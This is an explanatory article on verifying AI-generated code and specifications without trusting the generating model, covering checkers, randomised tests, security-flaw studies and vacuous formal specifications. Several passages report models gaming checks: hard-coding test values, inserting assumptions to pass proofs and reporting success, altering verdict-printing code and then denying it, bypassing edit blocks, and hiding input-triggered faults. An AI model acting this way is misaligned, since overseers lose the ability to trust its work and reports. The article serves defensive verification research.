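# Checking AI-generated code, rules and models without trusting the model that produced them

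## What it means to check an artifact without trusting its generator

Language models write large software systems, but they also write small things that people use on their own, such as a forty-line function, a set of rules for routing insurance claims, or a formula that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. Each of these is an *artifact*, and the AI model that produced it is its *generator*. Checking an artifact means finding out whether it is fit for use. Checking it without trusting the generator means using a method that would give the right answer even if the generator were careless or deceptive.

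The question matters for proposals to have a frontier model (one of the most capable available) write a small artifact and then deploy only the artifact. A forty-line program stays fixed, takes little compute to run and can be inspected in a way that the model behind it can't. That advantage disappears if the only reason to trust the program is trust in the model, because every doubt about the model is then also a doubt about the program.

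### A sorting function

An artifact's *specification* is a precise statement of what it must do. For a generated function that should sort a list of whole numbers in increasing order, the specification has two parts. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second part is easy to forget, but without it, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

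Suppose the function sorts numbers by putting them into a set, which holds each value only once, and reading them back in order. Given 3, 1, 2 it returns 1, 2, 3, but given 3, 1, 3 it returns 1, 3 and has lost a number. Detecting this error requires an *oracle*, which is any means of determining the right output for an input, or at least whether an output is acceptable. The oracle could be an older sorting program or a direct test that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) recommends the direct test and calls it validation, because it examines the result and not the program that produced it. Comparing the contents of two long lists exactly can take a lot of computation, so the guide suggests using a hash function to turn each element into a scrambled number, combining those numbers with an operation that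 ignores order, and comparing the totals for input and output.

If none of the test lists contains a repeated number, the faulty function passes, which is a *false acceptance*. A *false rejection* is the opposite error, in which a sound artifact fails. For example, the oracle might be an old program that sorts customers by age and lists two forty-year-olds in a different order from the new program, though the specification allows either order. Strict checkers tolerate more false rejections to get fewer false acceptances, because a false rejection wastes work, whereas a false acceptance lets a faulty artifact into use. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) makes this trade explicitly. It describes a system in which AI agents write programs, proofs and proof checkers, and a checker may reject a correct proof but must never accept a wrong one.

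The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be correct. For the sorting function, it includes the specification, the oracle, the language interpreter and the few lines that print "pass" or "fail". Those last lines deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) reports an adapter that searched a proof checker's output for the word VERIFIED, which also appears in the checker's failure message, NOT VERIFIED. Philipp found a similar problem when he tested his checkers with deliberate faults. A version that printed "verified" on every rejection still passed its own formal verification, because the proof did not cover the code that printed the verdict.

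A trusted base need not be small. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) presents a tool that rewrites programs to run faster and a checker that approves each rewrite. The checker works out again every fact it relies on, so no bug in the 5,352 lines outside the trusted base can cause a false acceptance, but the checker itself takes 9,921 lines. The separation is still useful because developers can add more ambitious optimisations without adding to what a reviewer must trust.

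### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, because the first one that leaves no remainder is 83. Confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, whether it came from a number theorist or a lucky guess. Because this check doesn't depend on the source of the answer, even an unreliable generator can be useful. *Automation and Validation* argues that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to anyone who can identify the other 10%.

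*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a witness with each answer, meaning evidence that a simple checker can confirm. One example asks whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins different colours. A bare "yes" or "no" would give the user nothing to check, so the program can return the colouring with a "yes" and a closed loop of odd length, around which two colours cannot alternate, with a "no". To confirm the "no", the user only has to check the loop, and does not need to know why such a loop exists whenever the colouring fails.

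"This program has a bug" can also be confirmed with a single input, such as 3, 1, 3. "This program has no bug" can't, because it is a claim about every input, and a function of just two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> of them. Philipp describes the same difference in solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. A solver that answers "satisfiable" can provide the solution, which anyone can check by substituting it into the formula, but an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no solution to check. Security analysts often hope for "unsatisfiable", since it can mean that no path of attack exists.

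A solver can show that a set of conditions has no solution by supplying a proof that a checker can follow. Philipp gives one small enough to follow by hand, for four conditions on two statements x and y: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y". If x is false, the first condition forces y to be true and the second then fails, so x must be true. But then the third condition forces y to be true and the fourth fails, so no combination works. The solver had to find this argument, while a checker only has to follow the steps in the order listed. In the same way, a generator can attach to its code a formal proof that the code meets its specification. Without such a proof, testing can show at most that nobody has found a fault yet.

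### Program checkers and Freivalds' test

There is a middle course between believing a program and proving it correct, which is to check each answer as it arrives. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed the idea into a theory. Their program checker is a second program that may run the first one and then outputs CORRECT or BUGGY for a particular input. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives the two conditions it must meet:

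1. If the program is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT on every input.
2. If the program is wrong on this input, the checker outputs BUGGY, except with a tiny probability.

The definition leaves one case open. When the program is right on this input and wrong on some other, either verdict is allowed. So CORRECT vouches for a single answer, and BUGGY means that the program has a fault somewhere, perhaps not here. The checker may also rerun the program on altered inputs, and for that reason, as *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) points out, checking in this sense can take longer than the original work. Rerunning the program on the *same* input achieves little: it can expose a passing hardware failure, but a fault in the code will simply repeat itself. (Asking the generator for a fresh program and comparing the two is another matter.)

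The standard example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A program is given two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, and returns C as their product. Alexandrova and Lei (2013) set out the procedure for checking C in *CSE525*, lecture notes on randomised algorithms. The checker chooses a column r of n entries, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A to get A(Br), and computes Cr. It accepts C if the two columns agree. Because it computes Br first, the checker never has to multiply two matrices.

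With exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes. With rounded decimals, A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is right, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A wrong product may pass or fail, depending on r. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) gives a two-by-two example. Let A and B both be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so AB is also the identity, and suppose the program returns a C whose rows are (0, 1) and (0, 1). For r = (1, 1), A(Br) and Cr are both (1, 1), so C passes. For r = (1, 0), A(Br) is (1, 0) and Cr is (0, 0), so C fails. C also fails for r = (0, 1), but any C passes for r = (0, 0). The wrong product therefore passes for two of the four columns of 0s and 1s.

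For matrices of any size, a wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. With every coin toss except the j-th fixed, the i-th entry of Dr has two possible values, one for each outcome of the j-th toss. These values differ by d, so at most one of them is zero, and at least one outcome of the j-th toss reveals the error. This holds whatever the other tosses were, which gives the bound of 1/2. A wrong product therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty rounds.

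Spot checks do far worse than Freivalds' test. If a 1000 × 1000 product has a single wrong entry, recomputing one entry at random finds it one time in a million. A round of Freivalds' test finds it at least half the time and takes three matrix-by-column products, or about 3n² multiplications. Twenty rounds at this size take about 60 million multiplications, while redoing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. Below about n = 60, twenty rounds take more multiplications than redoing the product. *Maverick* (2026), which deals with checking language-model computations done on someone else's machine, notes that the test doesn't help with the product of a matrix and a single column, because the check takes as much work as computing the product.

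The randomised test is fast because it tosses coins. Chen proved that a checker that tosses no coins and must be right on every input has the same exponent as multiplication itself, meaning that its steps grow with n at essentially the same rate. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, sets out a multiplication method whose steps grow roughly as n<sup>2.25</sup>. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 which argues that no method can beat that rate and comes with a partial machine-checked proof. The randomised test needs only about n² steps whether or not a faster multiplication method exists.

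So the tosses have to be unpredictable. A program that could predict that r would be (1, 1) every time could return the faulty C above and pass all twenty rounds. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) prevents this by fixing the candidate product before deriving any random column. It also draws the column's entries from a very large range of numbers instead of from 0 and 1, so three rounds reduce the chance that a given wrong product passes to below 1 in 2<sup>182</sup>.

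The test checks one product at a time, so protecting a generated multiplication routine in daily use means running the test on every output. Even then, it checks only the output, so a routine that returned correct products while secretly copying the matrices to an outside server would pass every round.

### Three assumptions about the generator

How much a check proves depends on what the generator might be doing. The mildest assumption is that its mistakes are unintentional. Its faults are then unrelated to the check, so even a fixed, public set of tests is informative if the inputs resemble those of real use. A fault that affects one input in a hundred has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 random tests. The checker needs an oracle, a source of expected results, that does not share the generator's misunderstandings. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from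 the makers of the proof assistant Lean, observes that testing finds nothing when the tests and code rest on the same wrong assumption. For example, if a model treats removing duplicates as part of sorting, it will write tests that expect the duplicates to be gone, and its faulty code will pass.

A generator may instead optimise for passing the check if its training or task rewards a passing verdict. The essay's example is Anthropic's C compiler, built with parallel AI agents, which hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that made failing proof steps pass by inserting an assumption, and then reported success. To guard against this, the checker needs tests that the generator has not seen, and random choices made after the artifact is final. The generator must also be unable to change the tests, the specification or the code that reports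 the verdict, and instructing it not to change them is not enough. Philipp's system was meant to block edits to finished specifications, but two of the three ways he tried to get around the block worked until he repaired it.

The most pessimistic assumption is that the generator hides faults, either on its own or because somebody tampered with its training data. For example, a sorting function might work on every list except those containing one particular 64-bit number. The probability that a million random numbers would include it is about 5 in a hundred trillion, but whoever planted the fault could trigger it at will. The checker can therefore learn very little from failure rates measured on random inputs. The hash shortcut for comparing lists also becomes less reliable, because a generator that knows the hash function can search for a different list with the same total.

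The checker needs a guarantee that does not depend on the generator's behaviour. This can be a proof that covers all inputs or a test of each output with fresh randomness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example of such a test. A language model asserts that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one of its J requirements, chosen at random, against fixed records. If a conflict exists, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. This is a weak check for a long schedule, but the minimum probability is known and holds however well the model argues.

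The evidence rarely shows whether a generator's errors are honest mistakes or gaming. Philipp caught a good deal of faulty work from his agents and says he cannot tell from his data which it was. The choice of assumption therefore has to depend on how much harm would follow from accepting faulty work. It is reasonable to assume honest mistakes when checking a script that renames holiday photographs, but not when checking code that approves payments.

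### What the generator supplies about its own work

Under all three assumptions, nothing the generator supplies counts towards the verdict until somebody has checked it. Philipp writes that "evidence produced by an agent about its own work does not count", and his project gave him reasons to think so. One formal definition that his agents wrote failed four of six independent reviews, while the agents' own validation tool reported full success every time. In a separate exercise, an agent instructed to attack the system altered the function that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

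The rule applies to explanations, specifications and labels as well as test results. Zhang and colleagues stress that an explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. A reader who finds it convincing has therefore learned little about the artifact. If the generator writes the specification, it may omit requirements that its code violates. If it writes the labels, the "right answers" used to score a predictive model, a high score shows only that the predictive model agrees with the generator.

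Material from the generator can still be useful. If a test written by the generator fails, and a person confirms from the specification that the expected output was right, the fault is real regardless of where the test came from. A witness or a proof can also come from any source, because it can be checked independently. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* converts its proofs with a program that doesn't need to be trusted, because a bad conversion can only make the final check fail.

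## Security flaws and subtle errors found in generated code

Estimates of how often generated code contains a security flaw range from about one in eight programs to nine in ten applications. Much of the difference comes from what researchers asked the models to write and how they looked for flaws, so a checker needs to know the method to interpret a rate. A security flaw is a weakness that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal another customer's records. A program can have such a flaw and still do everything its user asked for, so ordinary testing tends to miss it.

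In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 programming scenarios chosen for their security risk. They found flaws in 40% of its suggestions, as Blain and Noiseux (2026) recount in *Broken by Default*. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a 2022 user study by Neil Perry and colleagues, in which people working with an AI assistant produced code with clearly weaker security than people working without one, yet more often thought their code was safe.

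### Scanners, attack tests and solvers

A scanner reads source code without running it and reports passages that match known insecure patterns. It is easy to use, but it misses any flaw that its rules do not describe. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of two checks that the team behind SecurityEval, a set of security-related programming tasks, ran on the same Copilot samples. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Anyone who relied on the scanner alone would have missed about three in four of the flawed samples. Scanners also raise false alarms, because a passage that resembles a flaw may be harmless in context.

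Checking code by matching its text is especially risky when the model that generated it may be gaming the check. Wu, Ge and colleagues (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 2026) collected real vulnerabilities and their existing tests, and found that many of the tests inspected the source text, so a program could sometimes pass if it contained particular comments. They rewrote each test to attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the lines of the genuine fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which don't change how it runs, and kept only the tests that this program still failed.

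An attack test runs the program on an input meant to trigger a particular weakness. For a function that unpacks archives, the input might be an archive containing a file whose name points outside the destination folder. If a file appears outside that folder, the function has the flaw. A pass proves much less, so attack tests give only a minimum rate of flaws for the code they cover. A program that does nothing passes every attack test, so researchers count code as secure only if it also passes functional tests, which check that it does its job.

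A solver can check all inputs at once. Blain and Noiseux express the condition for a fault as a formula and use the solver to search for values that satisfy it. Their typical example is a line of C that reserves memory for n four-byte integers. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2<sup>32</sup>, so for n = 2<sup>30</sup> + 1 the product 4n comes out as 4 instead of 4,294,967,300. The program then writes about a billion integers into memory reserved for one.

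Seven models wrote 3,500 programs in response to 500 security-sensitive requests, and the method flagged flaws in 55.8% of them. That figure includes pattern matches that the solver had not confirmed. The solver proved 1,055 findings, so at most 30% of the programs had a proven flaw. In an earlier set of 250 programs, it proved flaws in 90. Six standard tools, including CodeQL, flagged two of those 90, both for a risky function other than the one with the proven flaw.

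Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool, and the comparison favours the tool because the 90 flaws are, by construction, ones it can find. A solver's proof also holds only for the machine the formula describes. On a 64-bit computer, C normally calculates the size in 64 bits, so the product above fits. The formula is therefore part of the trusted base. Blain and Noiseux did test seven of their findings on running code, and six of the attacks worked.

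Language models can also review code, but counts from their reviews can be misleading. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write nine office scripts and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for no more than five flaws in each. It listed 45, the maximum allowed, so the total reflects the limit as well as the scripts. Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 programs that the models themselves had written, all with proven flaws, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Because the test included no sound code, it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly call sound code vulnerable.

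### The functionality-security gap

Santos de Moura and colleagues used attack tests to compare 32 models from seven families, including Google's, OpenAI's and five whose weights anyone can download. They tested three successive releases of each family's flagship model and, where one existed, its smaller, cheaper version. Each of the 119 tasks requires a single function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python that involves a security-sensitive operation, but the prompts don't mention security. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs.

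For each task, let p be the number of the 100 attempts that pass the functional tests, and b the number that pass both the functional tests and the attack test. The study uses three measures:

- **func@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts works. For one task it is 1 − C(100 − p, k)/C(100, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts come from the failures.
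- **func-sec@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts both works and is secure. The formula is the same with b in place of p.
- **The functionality-security gap** is func@k minus func-sec@k, after averaging each over the 119 tasks.

Suppose 90 of 100 attempts at a task work and only one of those is secure. With a single attempt, func@1 is 0.90 and func-sec@1 is 0.01, a gap of 0.89. With 50 attempts drawn from the 100, func@50 is 1 because only ten attempts fail, and func-sec@50 is 0.5 because half of all possible selections include the secure attempt. The gap shrinks to 0.5 although the code is no better. The 50-attempt figure is useful only to someone who can pick out the secure attempt, so the single-attempt figure is the relevant one for someone who generates a program once and uses it.

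With one attempt, the share of code that worked but failed the attack test ranged among the newest flagships from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code worked 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working code was insecure. Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly safer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, two releases earlier, because the share of code that both works and resists attack rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap between that share and the share that works barely changed, because the share that works rose by nearly as much, from 69% to 94%.

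Every family narrowed its gap significantly between its first and newest release, at one attempt or at 50, but none closed it. An earlier study by Alfonso Cannavale and colleagues had found no significant progress in Llama, Meta's open-weight family, and concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer. Llama now seems unrepresentative of open-weight models, since all five open-weight families in the larger study improved. The flagship and the smaller model from the same family differed significantly in nine of 22 comparisons, and the smaller model was less secure in eight of those nine. The tasks were public before most of these models appeared, so training on them may explain part of the improvement.

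### Flaws that persist and flaws that return

In every model family, size and release, nearly all the working samples were vulnerable to log injection because they didn't remove line breaks from logged messages. For example, a program might write the time, the word "Received" and a user's message on one line of a log. If the message contains a line break followed by a fake entry, the log gains a second line that looks genuine. A similar omission in web response headers was almost as common. GPT-5 avoided the header flaw in more than half of its working samples, so models can do this, but its successor lost part of that gain.

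Some flaws returned in newer models. When a task called for searching a text, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, but the newest ones treat the search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. Certain patterns take an extremely long time to match against certain texts. In this task the attacker supplies both, so one request can tie up the computer. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 worst types of weakness. A checker should repeat the security tests whenever the generator changes, even if the new model is better overall.

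The choice of programming library can affect security more than the choice of model. For example, websites issue signed tokens that let users prove who they are. A secure program checks the token's signature and accepts only a signing algorithm chosen in advance. Across all 32 models combined, 73% of the working samples in Go and 71% in C were insecure, typically because they didn't restrict the algorithm, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before decoding a token, so nearly every Python sample names one.

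When loading YAML, a text format for settings and data, 80% of the working Python samples were insecure. The prompt imported an unsafe loader, and most samples used it. None of the working samples were insecure in JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default. Several types of weakness were tested with only one or two tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other code, but the cause was clear in the samples that the researchers read. A checker can look up the defaults of every library that an artifact calls.

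### Agents working on real projects

Coding agents often write insecure code, even though they can read files, run their code and revise it, unlike a model that writes a function in one go. Wu and colleagues gave six agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a set of source files, and checked the results with hidden tests. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 24.7%, although 89.1% of its solutions worked.

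That is a gap of 64 percentage points, compared with 13 for the same model on the single-function tasks. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured severe weaknesses with large fixes in large projects, so neither number is a general rate of flaws for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were working and secure, compared with 2.4% on tasks where the program had to refuse certain network destinations and 0.7% on tasks where it had to withhold information. A competent programmer checks array bounds without being told, but what a reply may reveal depends on a policy that nobody had stated. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but results on these two kinds of task remained among the lowest.

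An agent's own tests may not catch security flaws in its code. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, rebuilt a Java import feature and wrote 33 checks for it. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with an unsafe YAML loader.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 features of open-source Python projects. (Vibe coding means describing software in plain words and accepting an agent's code with little review.) For each feature, they found a commit (a recorded code change) in which developers had repaired a vulnerability. They went back to the version before the repair, deleted the feature and asked an agent to write it again. For the security tests, they used the tests that the developers had added with the repair, after revising any that were tied to one particular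 solution.

SWE-agent, running the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of these tasks but working, secure code for only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions had security flaws. In one, a password check for the web framework Django returned immediately if an account had no usable password instead of doing some dummy work first, so an attacker who times the responses can learn which usernames exist. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working, secure code only to 15.1%.

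*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and asked an agent to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. All five models did worse in the insecure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 91% to 42%. These percentages probably overstate how well the models did, because the researchers tried one known attack per task and counted any code that compiled as working. Still, the comparison gives a checker good reason to inspect the existing code that the generator had access to, since flaws there may reappear in the generated code.

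### Deployed applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found at least one confirmed security flaw in 182 of 200 web applications (91.0%). They collected 9,041 open-source applications with at least 90% AI authorship and drew the 200 at random from the 984 that were publicly accessible web applications. Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application in the sample and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate flaws. Another agent tried to establish whether an attacker could exploit each one, which left 1,287, and two of the researchers then confirmed 1,186 by hand. About two-thirds of the confirmed flaws were of high or critical severity.

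The 91% figure is a rate per application, and most of these applications had more than 5,000 lines. They contained 0.41 flaws per thousand lines overall, and those with up to 5,000 lines contained 0.85. At the higher density, thirty 40-line programs would contain about one flaw. This extrapolation is crude, because forty lines that handle passwords carry far more risk than forty lines of page layout, but the 91% figure clearly does not apply to small artifacts.

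More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a security rule that the application needed but nobody had written into the request, such as checking permissions on the server. Deng and colleagues then recreated the circumstances of 70 flaws with GPT-5.6 models. With a short, plain request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut the rate to 11.0%. With a detailed technical request, the rate was 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the details more literally.

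### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Generated code can also contain functional errors that are hard to notice. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 212 past commits from eight open-source C projects, most of them bug fixes of a few lines. They gave each model the affected file and the developer's description of the change, then replaced the original with the generated version. They ran the projects' tests where they could and read every change. GPT-4o got 69 of the 212 right, and the two smaller models got fewer. All three models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the kinds of error they made are more informative than the error rates.

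At least 69 of the 124 GPT-4o changes that passed their project's tests were wrong. This minimum comes from subtracting, for each project, the number of changes the researchers judged correct from the number that passed. In FFmpeg, a video-processing project, all 56 changes that the researchers could test passed, but they judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg changes correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong. Often the project had no test for the behaviour that the commit was meant to change.

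The 143 changes that GPT-4o got wrong fall into five groups:

| Error | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 76 | The program still used a piece of memory after releasing it |
| Name that does not exist | 29 | The code called a function that nobody had written |
| No change | 15 | GPT-4o returned the old code and stated that it had fixed the bug |
| Partial fix | 14 | A memory leak needed repairs in two places, and GPT-4o made one |
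| Deletion of unrelated code | 9 | Three cases disappeared from the code that handles special characters |

A C compiler rejects the invented names immediately, but an unchanged program still passes every test it passed before. Only a test of the new behaviour can expose it.

Invented names do more harm when no error exposes them. A model may recommend a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can then register that name and deliver malicious code to anyone who installs it. Checking that the package exists is not enough, because the attacker may already have created it. Deng and colleagues traced 13 flaws to invented technical facts. One application called an encryption function that its library does not contain, and the error handling hid the failure, so the application kept running without effective encryption. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes generated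 code for SHA-1, a standard hash function, that compiled but returned wrong values. That error is easy to catch, because anyone can compare the output with published values.

### Comparison with human-written code

High rates of flaws in generated code do not show that people write better code. Zhao and colleagues chose each SusVibes task because a human developer had once got it wrong, and Deng and colleagues had no comparable group of human-written applications. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment by Owura Asare and colleagues, who tested Copilot only on situations where developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the developers' flaw more often than it produced the fix, but not every time.

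Chong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running the same scanner on both versions of their 212 commits. It reported 61 issues in the human code and 159 in GPT-4o's. However, 71 of GPT-4o's issues were invented names or other errors that stop a program from compiling, which leaves 88 to compare with the 61 in the human code. The comparison also set GPT-4o's first drafts against finished human code that the projects had accepted. Qwen3-Coder, one of the smaller models, had only 53 issues, but 44 of its changes were empty or incomplete, so the scanner had less code to check.

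An earlier study that Livshits summarises found smaller differences. GPT-4o's solutions to programming puzzles had 11.2% more security issues than human solutions, and its implementations of standard algorithms had 7.1% more. These comparisons all rely on scanners and on a model from 2024, so they do not settle whether current models write safer code than a typical programmer.

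## Stating what the artifact must do, and checking that statement

A formal specification of a function has two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs that the function must handle, and the *postcondition* describes what must be true of the output whenever the input meets the precondition. For a function that should return the largest element of a list of whole numbers, the precondition is that the list is not empty. Without this precondition, no function could meet the specification, because an empty list has no largest element. The specification allows the function to do anything when the list is empty, so the caller must make sure never to pass it an empty list.

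The postcondition is harder to get right. Each of the first three attempts below admits a program that is plainly wrong.

| Postcondition | A wrong program that satisfies it | Its output for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Return 17 for every list | 17 |
| The result is at least 0 | Return 0 for every list | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every element | Add up the elements, ignoring minus signs | 15 |
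| The result is at least as large as every element and is in the list | None | – |

"At least 0" is also too strict, because a correct function returns −2 for the list −4, −2. The last postcondition allows exactly one output. If r and s both satisfy it, then r is at least s because s is in the list, and s is at least r because r is in the list, so they are equal. Requiring only that the result be in the list would not be enough, because a program could always return the first element. If the function can change the list, the postcondition has to refer to the list's original contents. Otherwise a program could overwrite every number with 0 and return 0.

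A *vacuous specification* is one so weak that wrong programs satisfy it. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its postcondition for every permitted input. If the postcondition is only "the result is at least 0", the verifier will accept "return 0". The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the program does what was intended. A bad precondition can also let wrong programs through. If it permits only lists with one element, "return the first element" verifies even if it would be wrong for longer lists. If the precondition contradicts itself, it permits no inputs, so every program verifies.

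### Three levels of "verified"

A report that a program is "verified" can therefore mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this problem by reproducing an existing pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming tasks, ten times per task. They counted how many programs the verifier accepted, how many had any postcondition, and how many had a postcondition that referred to a condition defined in the separate specification.

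| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with one tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, the verifier had shown, for example, that the program would finish and would not read past the end of a list, but not that its answer met any stated requirement. A likely reason is that the model copied the form of the example in the pipeline's prompt, which has no postcondition. Most of the programs were fine, but the evidence for that comes from the ordinary tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed.

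The 1.9% does not measure how many specifications are meaningful. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is vacuous, because a programmer can write a good requirement directly into the postcondition ("the result is twice the input") without naming anything in another file. Conversely, a postcondition can refer to a named condition that is always true.

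Their own, stricter pipeline rejects any component whose postcondition lacks the reference. In Rust, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of tasks and 1,545 for another, but 11.48% of the first set and 14.82% of the second still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, and the totals don't show how many come from incomplete specifications.

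### Running the postcondition on good and bad outputs

Reading a specification carefully does not reliably reveal what is missing from it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification does not require the common elements to be in the result.

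A mechanical check can catch a faulty postcondition before any code is written. The checker collects inputs with known correct outputs, adds some wrong outputs for the same inputs, and evaluates the postcondition on each pair. The postcondition is *sound* if it accepts all the correct outputs and *complete* if it rejects all the wrong ones. For example, a postcondition for the maximum of the list 5, 3, 7 should accept 7 and reject 0, 5 and 8. Requiring only that the output be at least as large as every element wrongly accepts 8, and requiring only that it be in the list wrongly accepts 5.

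In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested postconditions against correct and wrong outputs for a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Their tool Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an output. The correct outputs came from reference solutions that had passed the contest site's own tests. To get wrong outputs, they had a language model write five plausible but flawed solutions per problem, made small automatic changes to the reference code, and altered correct outputs directly. Problems had an average of 246 correct cases and 2,255 wrong ones.

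These cases exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, although human experts had reviewed the specifications for completeness. One problem asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8.

Vempaty and colleagues ran the same benchmark's checks on their own output. Of the 1,545 verified programs mentioned above, 1,316 passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those also had a precondition and postcondition that passed. The other 781 worked and were proved to meet their specifications, but those specifications failed the benchmark's checks.

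Not every postcondition can run as a program. Post2Exe could convert 85% of them, and the rest, such as claims about all whole numbers, went to human reviewers. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes an alternative for such postconditions, inserting the test case next to the specification as a statement and having the verifier decide whether it holds.

The choice of wrong outputs matters more than their number. Suppose a function should return the largest element of a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be in the list. Nearly all of a million random numbers would fail, so the checker might conclude that the postcondition is tight, even though the first element of the list always passes. Lahiri argues more generally that altered outputs should resemble the mistakes people and models make. The correct outputs, like any oracle, must come from a source other than the generator.

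### Checking that the specification rejects altered programs

The checker can also alter the program and run the verifier again. If the altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) present a tool that makes 40 kinds of small change to Dafny programs, such as swapping an operator. They ran it on 794 real programs, examined a subset of the altered versions that still verified, and found five weak specifications.

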